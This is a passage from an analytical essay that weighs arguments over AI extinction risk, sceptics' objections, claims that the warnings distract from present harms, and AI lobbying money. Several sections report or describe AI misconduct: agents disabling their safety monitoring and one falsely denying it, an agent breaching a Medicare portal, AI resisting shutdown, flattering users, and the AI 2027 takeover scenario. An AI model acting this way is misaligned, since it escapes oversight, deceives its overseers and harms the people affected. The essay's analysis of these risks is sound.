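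The break-even formula gives a rough estimate of the risk that would justify such a ban. Suppose the ban cost the United States 1 percent of GDP in the first year, 2 percent in the second, and so on for 20 years, as the missed benefits accumulated. The total would be about $65 trillion. If the ban halved the risk, it would be worth that cost at a total extinction risk above about 3.8 percent. Scher and colleagues use 10 percent, which is well above that level, but the median AI expert in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave 3 percent, which is below it. If AI would otherwise have made the economy grow much faster, as Amodei expects, the break-even point would be higher.

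Amodei rejects a halt as "infeasible and undesirable". He thinks it is possible to build AI safely and wants democracies to build it first, whereas Scher and colleagues think nobody knows how to build superintelligence safely. Their policies towards China differ accordingly. Amodei wants to deny China advanced chips while discussing safety with it, but the treaty Scher and colleagues propose needs China as an equal partner that lets inspectors see its chips. Export controls might give American negotiators something to offer in return for those inspections, but they might also persuade Chinese leaders that American talk of safety is a way of holding their country back.

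## The view that the danger is not real

Every measure from incident reports to a treaty is harder to justify if AI could never cause extinction. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which drafted the treaty, has published a compact version of the argument that it could. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, make four claims about superintelligence:

1. AI abilities do not stop at the human level.
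2. A superintelligent AI would very probably pursue goals.
3. Its goals would very probably be the wrong ones.
4. A superintelligent AI with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous.

Anyone who thinks the danger is unreal has to reject at least one of these claims, usually by saying that superhuman AI won't come soon, that it wouldn't be hostile or uncontrollable, or that it couldn't kill everyone. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments*, an informal list, labels people who hold these views "Fizzlers", "Why-skeptics" and "How-skeptics". Evidence for one view may not support another, but they are easy to confuse because each implies that AI will not kill us. Pinker draws on all three in his exchange with Alexander, which ran from September to November 2026.

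### Intelligence as a set of mechanisms

The first argument in Pinker's open letter is about what intelligence is. He complains that doom scenarios treat it as a single quantity, which rises from animals to dull people, clever people, AI and finally a superintelligence with "perfect omniscience". Pinker thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others. The argument goes roughly like this:

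1. Intelligence is a set of abilities to solve particular kinds of problem, and these need not grow together or without limit.
2. No system can learn more about the world than observation and experiment allow.
3. The extinction scenarios need an AI that can solve any problem and knows everything.
4. Therefore the scenarios need something that cannot exist.

Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that he needs nothing of the kind. He argues that OpenAI's GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the models will surpass people in intelligence. He accepts that progress will level off eventually, but sees no good argument for expecting that to happen just below human ability.

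Alexander also reviews Pinker's record, and says Pinker has doubted at each stage since 2019 that AI would get much better. In 2022 Marcus noticed that GPT-3 failed at questions like how many trophies are on a table if you put down two and add another. Alexander thought larger models would stop making such mistakes, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who took part in that argument, recalls in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* that GPT-3's blunders impressed Pinker and Marcus more than its abilities did, and that he and Alexander had the opposite reaction. In 2023 Pinker said of AI, "I doubt it will improve exponentially." GPT-4 could add the trophies, and Alexander points out that by October 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Pinker's idea of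 intelligence could still be right, but it has been a poor guide to what AI would fail at next.

Alexander then defends the idea that intelligence is a single quantity. People who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*. Researchers have found something similar in rats, primates and birds. Alexander says the same is true of AI, since the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without special training in those skills.

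The tendency of AI models' skills to improve together is weaker evidence for a general factor than it sounds. Newer models are larger and learn from more data of every kind, so their skills would probably rise together even if the skills had little in common. Similarly, newer cars are faster, safer and more comfortable than old ones, but this doesn't show that a general factor underlies those qualities.

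However, Alexander's conclusion doesn't depend on *g*. If intelligence is a set of separate mechanisms, as Pinker thinks, companies could improve them one by one. A system that was better than any person at AI research, hacking, persuasion and planning would be dangerous even if it couldn't fold laundry.

Pinker's point about observation and experiment is stronger. AI has had its most striking successes in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check an answer quickly. A new drug still needs trials on patients, and a new weapon needs tests. The need for such testing would slow a superintelligence down in the physical world, though it could run many experiments at once and would make better use of the results. The argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that AI could go from human ability to mastery of the world in a few days, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it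 could do so in twenty years.

### Why a machine would want power

Pinker's argument about motive goes back to his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, where he wrote that intelligence is skill at finding ways to reach a goal, and that the goal has to come from somewhere else. He argued that people want power because they are the product of natural selection, which is competitive. Engineers design AI to be useful, so in his view intelligence alone should not make it want to rule. A reader commenting on the Aaronson debate summed up the view as a complaint that worried people project a "will to power" onto software. Pinker returned to the question in November 2026, in an interview with Michael Shermer called *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*.

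The usual reply, known as instrumental convergence, is that an AI could seek power without valuing it for its own sake, because power is useful for almost any goal. Suppose an AI can either let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If its goals ranked the ten outcomes at random, there would be a 90% chance that its top-ranked outcome required staying on. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind in 2021.

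But developers don't choose an AI's goals at random, and an AI that resists being switched off need not try to take over the world. Many goals are also easier to reach by cooperating with the people who own resources such as power stations. So instrumental convergence is a good answer to the claim that a dangerous AI would need a desire to dominate, but it doesn't establish that an AI would try to disempower everyone.

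According to Robbins, Alexander himself answers that a machine can have goals its builders never intended. It might draw the wrong general lesson from its training, or find shortcuts to whatever the training rewards. This reply is stronger because it depends on how training works rather than on imaginary random goals. Chatbots that flatter their users may be a mild example. Their developers wanted helpful answers, but the people rating them also liked praise, so the models learned to give it.

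Pinker considers the paperclip scenario self-refuting. In *Enlightenment Now* he asked how an AI could be brilliant enough to rearrange matter but too stupid to see that nobody wanted their body made into paperclips. The scenario is not contradictory if the AI understands what people meant but pursues something else. Similarly, a student may know that her teacher wants her to understand the subject but care only about her exam marks.

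Even if training produces some wrong goals, engineers might learn to correct them. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne call this the "alignment survival story", in which AI becomes extremely powerful but does not destroy humanity because people have given it human values. They doubt it partly because they find the record of existing alignment techniques "uninspiring".

Mechanize's *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* argues that everyday use of AI is direct evidence against Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligence would be fatal. Mechanize is a start-up that makes training environments for AI, so it has a commercial interest in the question. It points out that millions of people use AI every day, in situations unlike its training and often with new tools, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone.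 It accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of preferring a theoretical comparison between training and biological evolution to this evidence.

Good behaviour by weak systems is hardly evidence against the theory that a hostile AI would behave well until it was powerful enough to act, and Mechanize can fairly object that this makes the theory hard to refute. But today's models are probably not good enough at hiding their aims to be faking all of their good behaviour, so it is real evidence, at least about those models.

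### Chips, electricity and robots

According to Robbins, Pinker's November essay is also where he treats AI's reliance on chips and electricity that people produce as insurance against an apocalypse, while Alexander expects people to hand over control of these resources.

Pinker is right that AI currently depends on people. An AI that killed everyone tomorrow would soon stop running, because nobody would be left to fuel or repair the power stations. To survive, it would first need machines that could mine, build, repair and make chips without human help. A chip factory alone depends on thousands of specialised suppliers, so replacing the people who do this work would be slow and hard to hide.

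Alexander questions how long AI's dependence on people would protect them. Companies would have good reason to automate mines and factories if it saved money, so nobody would need to trick them into it. An AI could also control people while still depending on them, as dictators do with farmers, engineers and guards. Dependence therefore protects people from extinction much better than from loss of control. It also protects them only while they can still turn things off, so even someone convinced by Pinker has a reason to watch how much of the supply chain runs without humans.

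### Marcus on killing everyone

Pinker opens his November essay with one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander co-wrote and the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In that ending, a superintelligence waits until its developers believe they have made it safe. It cures most diseases, ends poverty and covers much of the land with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it decides the remaining humans are in the way, kills most of them with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors.

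Pinker remarks that 2027 was by then about six weeks away. The scenario's forecasters had considered that year the most likely for a leap in AI abilities, and in the scenario the killing comes three years after the leap. If everyone survives 2027, that will not refute the scenario, but a year without the leap would count against its timetable.

Marcus has the most careful argument against such an ending. For AI to kill all humans by 2030, he reasons, several things would have to go wrong together:

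- AI would have to become superintelligent.
- It would have to try to take over the world.
- People would have to fail to unplug it.
- It would then have to turn its advantage into the death of every human being.

Marcus expects the first of these eventually, but he doesn't believe machines are trying to take over or will try any time soon. He objects mainly to the last step. He says he has never seen anyone who predicts extinction explain it with any sophistication, and he finds the relevant part of Yudkowsky and Soares's book weak. He thinks they and others underestimate humanity and know nothing about how war works.

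Some arithmetic supports him. A weapon that killed 99.9 percent of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people would leave about 8 million alive, scattered across islands, mountains and submarines. To leave fewer than a thousand survivors, it would have to kill all but about one person in 8 million, a death rate that no plague or war has come close to.

People who fear extinction often reply that a beginner can't predict a chess champion's moves but can confidently predict who will win. They are right that our failure to think of a plan is weak evidence that none exists, especially when the planner is supposed to be cleverer than we are. But the comparison assumes that both sides start with equal resources. Humanity now has nearly all of the resources, and even the best chess program will lose if it starts with too few pieces.

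In *AI 2027*, the machines kill people only after being allowed to run much of the economy, which shifts the balance of power towards the machines before any fighting begins. Marcus's objection to the final step therefore weakens that scenario less than it weakens one in which an AI attacks from inside a few data centres. The objection also applies only to extinction. If the machines stopped before releasing the weapons in 2030, everyone would survive, but humanity would have permanently lost control of its future, which also counts as an existential catastrophe.

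Marcus's argument is stronger on timing. All four conditions would have to be met in about four years, and he can think each of them possible eventually while being nearly certain that they won't all be met by 2030. This answers Coxon well but is much less complete as a response to someone worried about 2050.

### El Louadi's missing steps

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, makes a more sweeping claim about evidence. El Louadi, who teaches at the University of Tunis, breaks the extinction argument into a chain and compares each link with the record up to November 2025:

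1. Extinction requires sustained recursive self-improvement, AI with its own strategic awareness, and misalignment that is lethal and that nobody can fix.
2. Sixty years after the mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion, nobody has observed any of these.
3. So the danger is speculative, and governments should concentrate on harms they can observe, such as lost jobs and concentrated power.

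The paper's best evidence is about AI self-improvement. El Louadi writes that the gains in experiments were modest and levelled off after one or two rounds, and that human researchers thought of every major advance in AI design from 2023 to 2025. Even when models trained by competing with themselves, people chose the goals and the rules.

The charts are less convincing. One shows AI improving smoothly since 2012, with no sudden acceleration. El Louadi labels the line as observed, but he calculated it from the growth in computing power, using a standard formula that relates computing power to a model's prediction error. The line would look smooth even if AI had started redesigning itself, because the formula leaves that possibility out.

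Another chart shows research spending rising from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. El Louadi sees this as diminishing returns. However, scores cannot exceed 100 percent, and the best models were already at around 90. A rise from 90 to 93.6 percent removes 36 percent of a model's mistakes, slightly more than the 29 percent removed by a rise from 44 to 60 percent.

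Requiring observation first is also a problem because, if "lethal misalignment" means misalignment that kills people on a huge scale, the first observation would be the disaster. El Louadi answers that sixty years without evidence should still make people more sceptical. It should, but only slightly, since *AI 2027* didn't predict an intelligence explosion by 2025.

### The record of 2026

In the year after El Louadi's paper, AI began doing things that he and Pinker had given reasons not to expect.

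Using internal company data, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up, with some uncertainty, to AI helping with the research. El Louadi's claim that AI progress shows no acceleration from AI itself is therefore out of date, at least at Anthropic. His claim that no system improves itself without people still holds, because Anthropic's researchers choose the goals and run the project.

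Faster progress isn't necessarily an explosion either. Suppose the first generation of models takes six months and each later one takes k times as long as the one before. If k is 0.8, the next generations take 4.8 months, 3.8 months and so on, and the total time for any number of generations stays below 6 / (1 − 0.8) = 30 months. That would be an explosion in Good's sense. If k is 1, generations keep arriving every six months. METR found that the pace had roughly doubled, but we can't infer from a single doubling whether each future generation will arrive faster than the last. Training runs and chip factories also take time, so k can't stay below 1 indefinitely. Pinker's point about the limits of experiment also applies.

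The evidence on how AI agents behave reflects less well on the companies. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, though the prime minister described the direct effects as minor. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two more cases, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought the cause might be harmless over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation.

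The same incidents have not persuaded sceptics. Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, calls the danger revealed by the Medicare breach mundane and says the companies are making it worse by fixating on a coming "machine god". Jerry Kaplan discusses the rogue agents with Lehmann (2026) in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*. He also rejects the predictions of doom and thinks the real risks lie elsewhere.

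Skeptics have a point, because nothing OpenAI has published requires an agent that wants power. But the worry about instrumental convergence never depended on that desire. An agent with no ambition could still weaken its monitoring, and so remove a human check, because the monitoring was in the way of finishing a task. The agents in the published cases overstepped while doing particular jobs, and there is no sign that they were preparing for anything later. Events in 2026 have therefore refuted the idea that AI will reliably stay within its instructions, but not the claim that it has no lasting plan against us.

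Pinker's confidence in engineers has held up less well. *Enlightenment Now* dismissed as absurd the idea that people clever enough to build a very powerful AI would give it control without testing how it works. In 2026 OpenAI gave agents enough freedom to attack other organisations' computers, in one case during testing. Those agents were nowhere near controlling the world, and OpenAI may well take more care with stronger ones. Still, Pinker's argument assumes that people will be prudent under commercial pressure, and the evidence for that is now mixed at best.

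METR has also reviewed whether current models could cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' wishes. Anthropic had said that, as of July 2026, the risk from its models was low. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

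That judgement supports Marcus against anyone who thinks the models of 2026 are about to kill us. But it rests on the models' limited capability, which METR found to be growing twice as fast as before, so a sceptic who relies on it needs another reason to expect safety once the models are stronger. Pinker's argument about motive might provide one, if it can be revised to account for goals that arise by accident in training. His point that AI needs human-made chips and power also holds for now, as does Marcus's complaint that nobody has convincingly explained how AI would kill us.

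### What each denial would justify

The three ways of denying the danger lead to different policies even when the people who hold them sound alike.

| Denial | What could still go wrong | Policy it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI will not come soon | The same disaster, later or sooner than expected | Measure progress and fund research; put off expensive restrictions |
| It would be neither hostile nor uncontrollable | People misuse obedient AI, or developers skip the work that makes it safe | Rules on misuse, and checks on developers if safety depends on them |
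| It could not kill everyone | A global catastrophe, or survival without control | Protection against pandemics and cyberattacks, and reliable ways to switch AI off |

Someone who thinks only that superhuman AI is far away has to keep checking that prediction, because it can go out of date. Marcus is fairly close to this position on superintelligence, which helps explain how he could dismiss extinction by 2030 and still sign the 2023 letter asking for a pause.

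The claim that AI would not be hostile or uncontrollable has two versions, with almost opposite consequences for policy. One is that AI would be safe whatever its developers did, which would make safety rules a waste of money. The other is that AI would be safe because competent engineers will do the work to make it safe, which would give governments a reason to check that they do. LeCun, who blamed the Hugging Face incident on leaky sandboxes, seems to hold the second.

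Doubting that AI could kill everyone changes the policy least. A disaster that killed a tenth of Americans would cost about $340 trillion at $10 million a life, a tenth of the loss from extinction. A $1 billion programme that removes 1 percent of the risk would then break even at an annual probability of disaster of 0.03 percent, up from 0.003 percent. But such a disaster is presumably much more likely than extinction, because far less has to go wrong.

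A sceptic can also combine the three denials, which makes a stronger case than any one alone. Suppose she is 80 percent sure that superhuman AI won't arrive this century, 80 percent sure that it wouldn't turn against us if it did, and 80 percent sure that it would fail to kill everyone if it tried. Her probability of extinction is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent over the century, which is about 0.008 percent a year. That is still above the break-even point for the $1 billion programme. She would need to be about 86 percent sure of each denial to reject that programme on extinction risk alone, but only about 61 percent sure of each to reject the trillion-dollar programme that halves the risk.

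## The view that the warnings distract from present harms or serve the companies

People can accept that superintelligence would be dangerous and still want to hear much less about it. Some think warnings of extinction distract from the harm AI already does. Others think the warnings, true or not, help the companies that build AI.

### The distraction argument

*Nature*'s 2023 editorial is an early statement of the complaint that the warnings distract from present harms. It concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" (quoted in Price). *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarises the editorial's two main reasons. The first is that stories about an all-powerful machine encourage countries to race for it, which brings the companies investment and weakens calls for regulation. The second is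 that they let a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion.

The British House of Lords took a milder view, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The Lords said apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and should not distract policymakers from problems such as cyberattacks and disinformation, but that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out. The article adds the complaint, on behalf of poorer countries, that rich ones worry about future suffering while ignoring suffering that has already begun. One of its examples is political misinformation in Kenya, which was a problem before language models.

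Swoboda and colleagues turn the distraction argument into premises and a conclusion:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - it increases hype and investment;
   - technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while arguing for self-regulation;
   - AI companies frame public discussion around future risks;
   - political leaders focus their legislation on AI that may exist later.
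2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms of today's AI.
3. Therefore it distracts from those harms.

The argument is valid, so the question is whether its premises are true. For each alleged effect of the warnings, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it is happening, whether the warnings cause it and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains that more simply. Executives are prominent in the debate, but their money and power make them prominent in debates about many industries. Companies also respond to present embarrassments, as Google did in February 2024 when it took an image generator offline after it produced historically inaccurate pictures.

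Swoboda and colleagues conclude that claims of distraction are "largely unsupported", though they accept that some distraction is possible. For example, a developer might have to choose between removing bias from its training data and work that would do more to prevent extinction. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, so the paper does not come from a neutral party. But its reasoning is easy to check and mostly sound.

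But the reconstruction requires the critics to show all four effects, when one would be enough. If a legislature had time for only one AI bill a year and used it to address extinction, people suffering from other harms would lose out, even if no executive had said anything and nobody had invested any money.

### Experiments on public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such warnings distract from present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*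 to keep the style constant. Participants rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, or how much those outcomes would matter. The June study asked about all three.

In every group in the June study, people considered present harms more likely than existential ones. Reading about extinction led people to rate AI's ability to cause it about a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale. It also raised their rating of AI's ability to cause present harms, by 0.18 points in February and by a smaller amount in June that might have been due to chance.

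One result points the other way. In May, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, and when researchers test that many, some will look true by luck. After a correction for this, the drop narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). In June, the estimate was a rise of 0.11 points. The simple average of the two is a drop of about 0.15 points, so any effect is probably small.

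The paper's title is therefore a little too strong. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said more carefully that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. The experiments also measured opinions just after people had read a few headlines. A minister with one free slot in the parliamentary timetable has to choose between two problems, even if people answering a survey can be very worried about both.

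Warnings of extinction may also have been too weak to distract many people from present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They argue that extinction warnings had not produced lasting public mobilisation, and found that people respond more to threats to their jobs, relationships and mental health.

That changed, at least for a while, when Coxon resigned in September 2026. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) cites polling suggesting that AI became more important to the public in a week than it had in the previous year. If warnings about extinction displace other concerns, they were most likely to do so then. Yet *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that eight weeks later, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. A Gallup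 poll found that opponents of data centres mainly cite the environment and their quality of life. This is not a controlled test, and people may find it easier to remember a building site near their house than a biased algorithm. Still, the warnings did not make voters forget their ordinary complaints about AI.

### Laws, grants and legislators' time

The actions of governments and foundations probably matter more than what people tell pollsters. Swoboda and colleagues cite evidence that Grunewald collected in 2023, after interest in extinction surged that spring. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as catastrophic risks. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in its 2021 grant. Google searches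 for most groups and researchers working on present harms held steady or rose. Copyright was a partial exception, because people searched for it somewhat less when interest in extinction was high, after allowing for general interest in AI.

Extinction dominated the agenda in one clear case, the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, where three of the four discussions about risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally deal with global problems, just as climate summits discuss warming more than local air pollution. That is reasonable, but bias and disinformation also cross borders.

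None of this evidence can show what would have happened without the warnings. The Ford Foundation, for example, might have given even more. Nobody seems to have measured how legislators and their staff divide their time. A researcher could count hearings, drafting hours and agency staff before and after 2023, but would still have to estimate what officials would have done without the warnings. Biden's order is little evidence of how officials divide their time, because a president can put any number of topics into one document.

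California is a better test because its legislature has to draft, amend and vote on each bill. In 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks and signed others about deepfakes. Swoboda and colleagues use this as evidence against the claim that the warnings distract from present harms. Newsom has since signed Senate Bill 53, which deals with catastrophic risks. Two weeks later, in October 2025, he signed a law that requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. So a legislature can handle both kinds of danger in one session. California's legislature is full-time and has a large staff, though, so smaller ones may find this harder.

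### Doom and ordinary security

Korman makes a narrower argument, about attention inside the companies. It runs roughly like this:

1. People who fear extinction imagine a superintelligence that can get past any security control.
2. If such a system is coming, containing it is hopeless, and the only protection is alignment, which means making AI that does not want to do harm.
3. So they neglect security controls, although these would prevent the failures that are happening now.

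As evidence that researchers think this way, Korman quotes an OpenAI employee, writing under the name Roon, who said that anyone who hopes to contain such systems through human ingenuity is "going to have a bad time". Korman's example of a present failure is the Medicare breach. OpenAI's agent entered the Australian portal on 18 June, and the company told the government on 10 September by emailing Medicare's public inbox. The government found no evidence that the agent had reached anyone's health records.

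OpenAI handled the breach badly, but Korman does not show that fear of extinction was the reason. Haste or poor organisation would explain it just as well. Many people who fear extinction want the measures he thinks they neglect. Amodei's plan would make developers protect their models from theft and report incidents, and California's 15-day reporting deadline addresses delays like OpenAI's. Researchers in AI control, a branch of safety research, assume that alignment has failed and look for ways to limit what a hostile system can do. Korman's criticism applies to people who have given up on containment, and he is right that they would be poor guides to the security of today's agents.

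The lawyer and programmer Matthew Butterick makes a similar complaint about newspapers in *Big AI to humanity* (2026). He calls the error the "Skynet fallacy", after the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. He thinks such scenarios mainly give people an outlet for their fear and suggest few realistic policy changes. He accepts, however, that AI agents can hack their way out of a closed environment, and notes that this has already happened. Butterick represents plaintiffs in eight of the 142 copyright lawsuits he counts against AI companies in the United States. Distraction is unlikely to matter much in those lawsuits, since judges have to decide the cases before them whatever the newspapers are discussing.

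### Advertising, delay and capture

People who think the warnings serve the companies can mean at least three things: that the warnings advertise the product, that they delay regulation, or that they bring about regulation that shuts out competitors. These claims require different evidence and partly conflict with each other.

The warnings have failed as advertising to the public. Rick Claypool of the consumer group Public Citizen told Sledge, in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), that companies had underestimated how much people dislike data centres and AI systems "that say they will automate jobs and maybe kill us all". But companies may care more about impressing investors, as Marcus argues, and investors may react differently to the same warnings.

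Some of the industry's harshest critics don't think the warnings are a sales trick. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, writes that Coxon and his colleagues "do believe what they are saying", but that this is no reason for anyone else to believe them. The science writer Philip Ball similarly argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry has spent years promoting a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and now seems to believe it. His main complaint is about who counts as an expert, and he is right that being able to build a system does not make someone an authority on what society will do with it. When Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that a greater than 10 percent chance of extinction was "not unreasonable", the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god", rather than asking where the number came from.

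AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit that studies automated decisions, has made the charge of delay most fully. Its head of journalism, Kayser-Bril, compares AI with tobacco in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026). In December 1953, the heads of several cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and agreed to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives have found a new method, talking about future harms so dramatic that present ones seem small. Some of them, including Elon Musk, signed the March 2023 letter calling for a pause, but none paused. At the time, the EU was negotiating its AI Act, which mostly addressed present problems such as discrimination. That September, the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction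 and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that American companies had drawn up. According to Kayser-Bril, a few months later she was pushing to weaken much of the act.

The sequence suggests that the warnings caused the weakening, but doesn't show it. Companies also had commercial objections to the act, and some European governments worried that it would hold back their own start-ups. The EU adopted the act in 2024 with rules on both discrimination and systemic risk. The executives may also have failed to pause because each would have lost ground by stopping alone. That fits Musk less well, since he was setting up a new AI company, xAI, in the same month. Kayser-Bril concedes that a secret plan is unlikely and thinks the executives simply noticed that the story worked.

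The third charge is regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that political groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of Trump accuse safety advocates of wanting rules that would favour Anthropic. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence is already making AI less transparent and concentrating it in fewer hands.

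This charge fits some rules better than others. California reserves its heaviest duties for the developers with the largest revenues, so its rules are poorly suited to protecting large companies from small ones. An expensive licence for every new model, or a limit on the speed of AI development that the leading companies negotiate among themselves, could protect those companies very well. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's treaty would end the leading companies' main line of research, so a wish to protect them cannot explain it.

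A company that wanted to delay regulation would hope for no rules, while one that wanted to capture its regulators would hope for strict ones. The two charges might fit different companies, and one company might want strict rules only for its competitors. But a critic who makes both charges against the same company should say which rules the company wants.

### Alexander's replies

Alexander thinks all the stories about corporate plots are "clearly false". His first argument is that experts with no ties to the big companies are just as worried. Most of the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues are academics. Hinton left Google in 2023, and Bengio was never affiliated with a major AI company. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he thought refusing might cost him $2 million in shares. LeCun, by contrast, runs an AI company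 and is not worried.

The surveys don't establish that outsiders and insiders worry equally, but for Alexander's argument it is enough that many people with nothing to gain are worried. Karpf raises a more serious objection, that nearly everyone in AI safety also belongs to the Rationalist community, a movement that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing on how to think clearly. Even people who are independent of the companies may therefore not have formed their views independently of one another. This weakens the testimony of former employees like Kokotajlo more than that of Hinton or the average academic in the surveys.

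Alexander's best evidence that the companies' leaders were worried before they had companies concerns Amodei. A 62-page record of an October 2013 debate shows him discussing the dangers of superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others. At the time, he did not work in technology, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he hoped companies could be made to cooperate on safety. He also hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested that the laboratories form a coalition. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win.

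This is good evidence that Amodei did not invent his fears to sell Claude, but it doesn't rule out a subtler role for money. Suppose that in 2015 a hundred people wanted to start AI companies, and investors preferred the ones who believed AI would transform or destroy the world. Even if every founder were sincere, the belief would be common among the successful ones because it attracted funding. So sincere people can give a distorted picture of expert opinion, which is another reason to give more weight to people outside the companies.

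Alexander also thinks such plots would be "incredibly dumb". The history that Kayser-Bril himself recounts supports Alexander, since the tobacco and nuclear industries both played down their dangers.

### Money on both sides

In the 2026 elections, AI industry investors paid to fight the people who give these warnings, which they would not have done if the warnings were simply good for the industry. Most of the money went through super PACs, American political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* and *Public First*, two pages of a tracker by the writer Molly White, describe the main networks.

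| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Light regulation, and a national law that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Largest known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million together | Anthropic, $20 million; Dario Amodei, $1 million |
| Election spending in the tracker | $37.6 million on 50 races | $23.3 million on 14 races |
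| Largest sum on one candidate | $8.2 million against Alex Bores | $13.2 million for Alex Bores |
| Linked group that need not name its donors | Build American AI | Public First Action |

Andreessen and Horowitz run a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI. Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. He lost the Democratic primary in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

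Neither network got much for its money. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reported in February that Leading the Future planned to spend $125 million. By the autumn it was mostly backing candidates in safe seats. Among competitive races in November, it spent the most on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Stan reports that AI super PACs spent a total of $79 million on congressional races. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and groups with undisclosed donors.

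By late June, the safety side had spent nearly $28 million on elections, compared with $22 million for groups that favour lighter rules (Fortune, 2026). Public First Action told Axios that it had raised $80 million, a quarter of it from Anthropic (*AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). The public does not know who gave most of the rest. Sledge reports that Anthropic has given the group money on condition that it not be used on elections. This condition limits election spending less than it seems to, because a group that receives money for other work can spend more of its remaining funds on elections.

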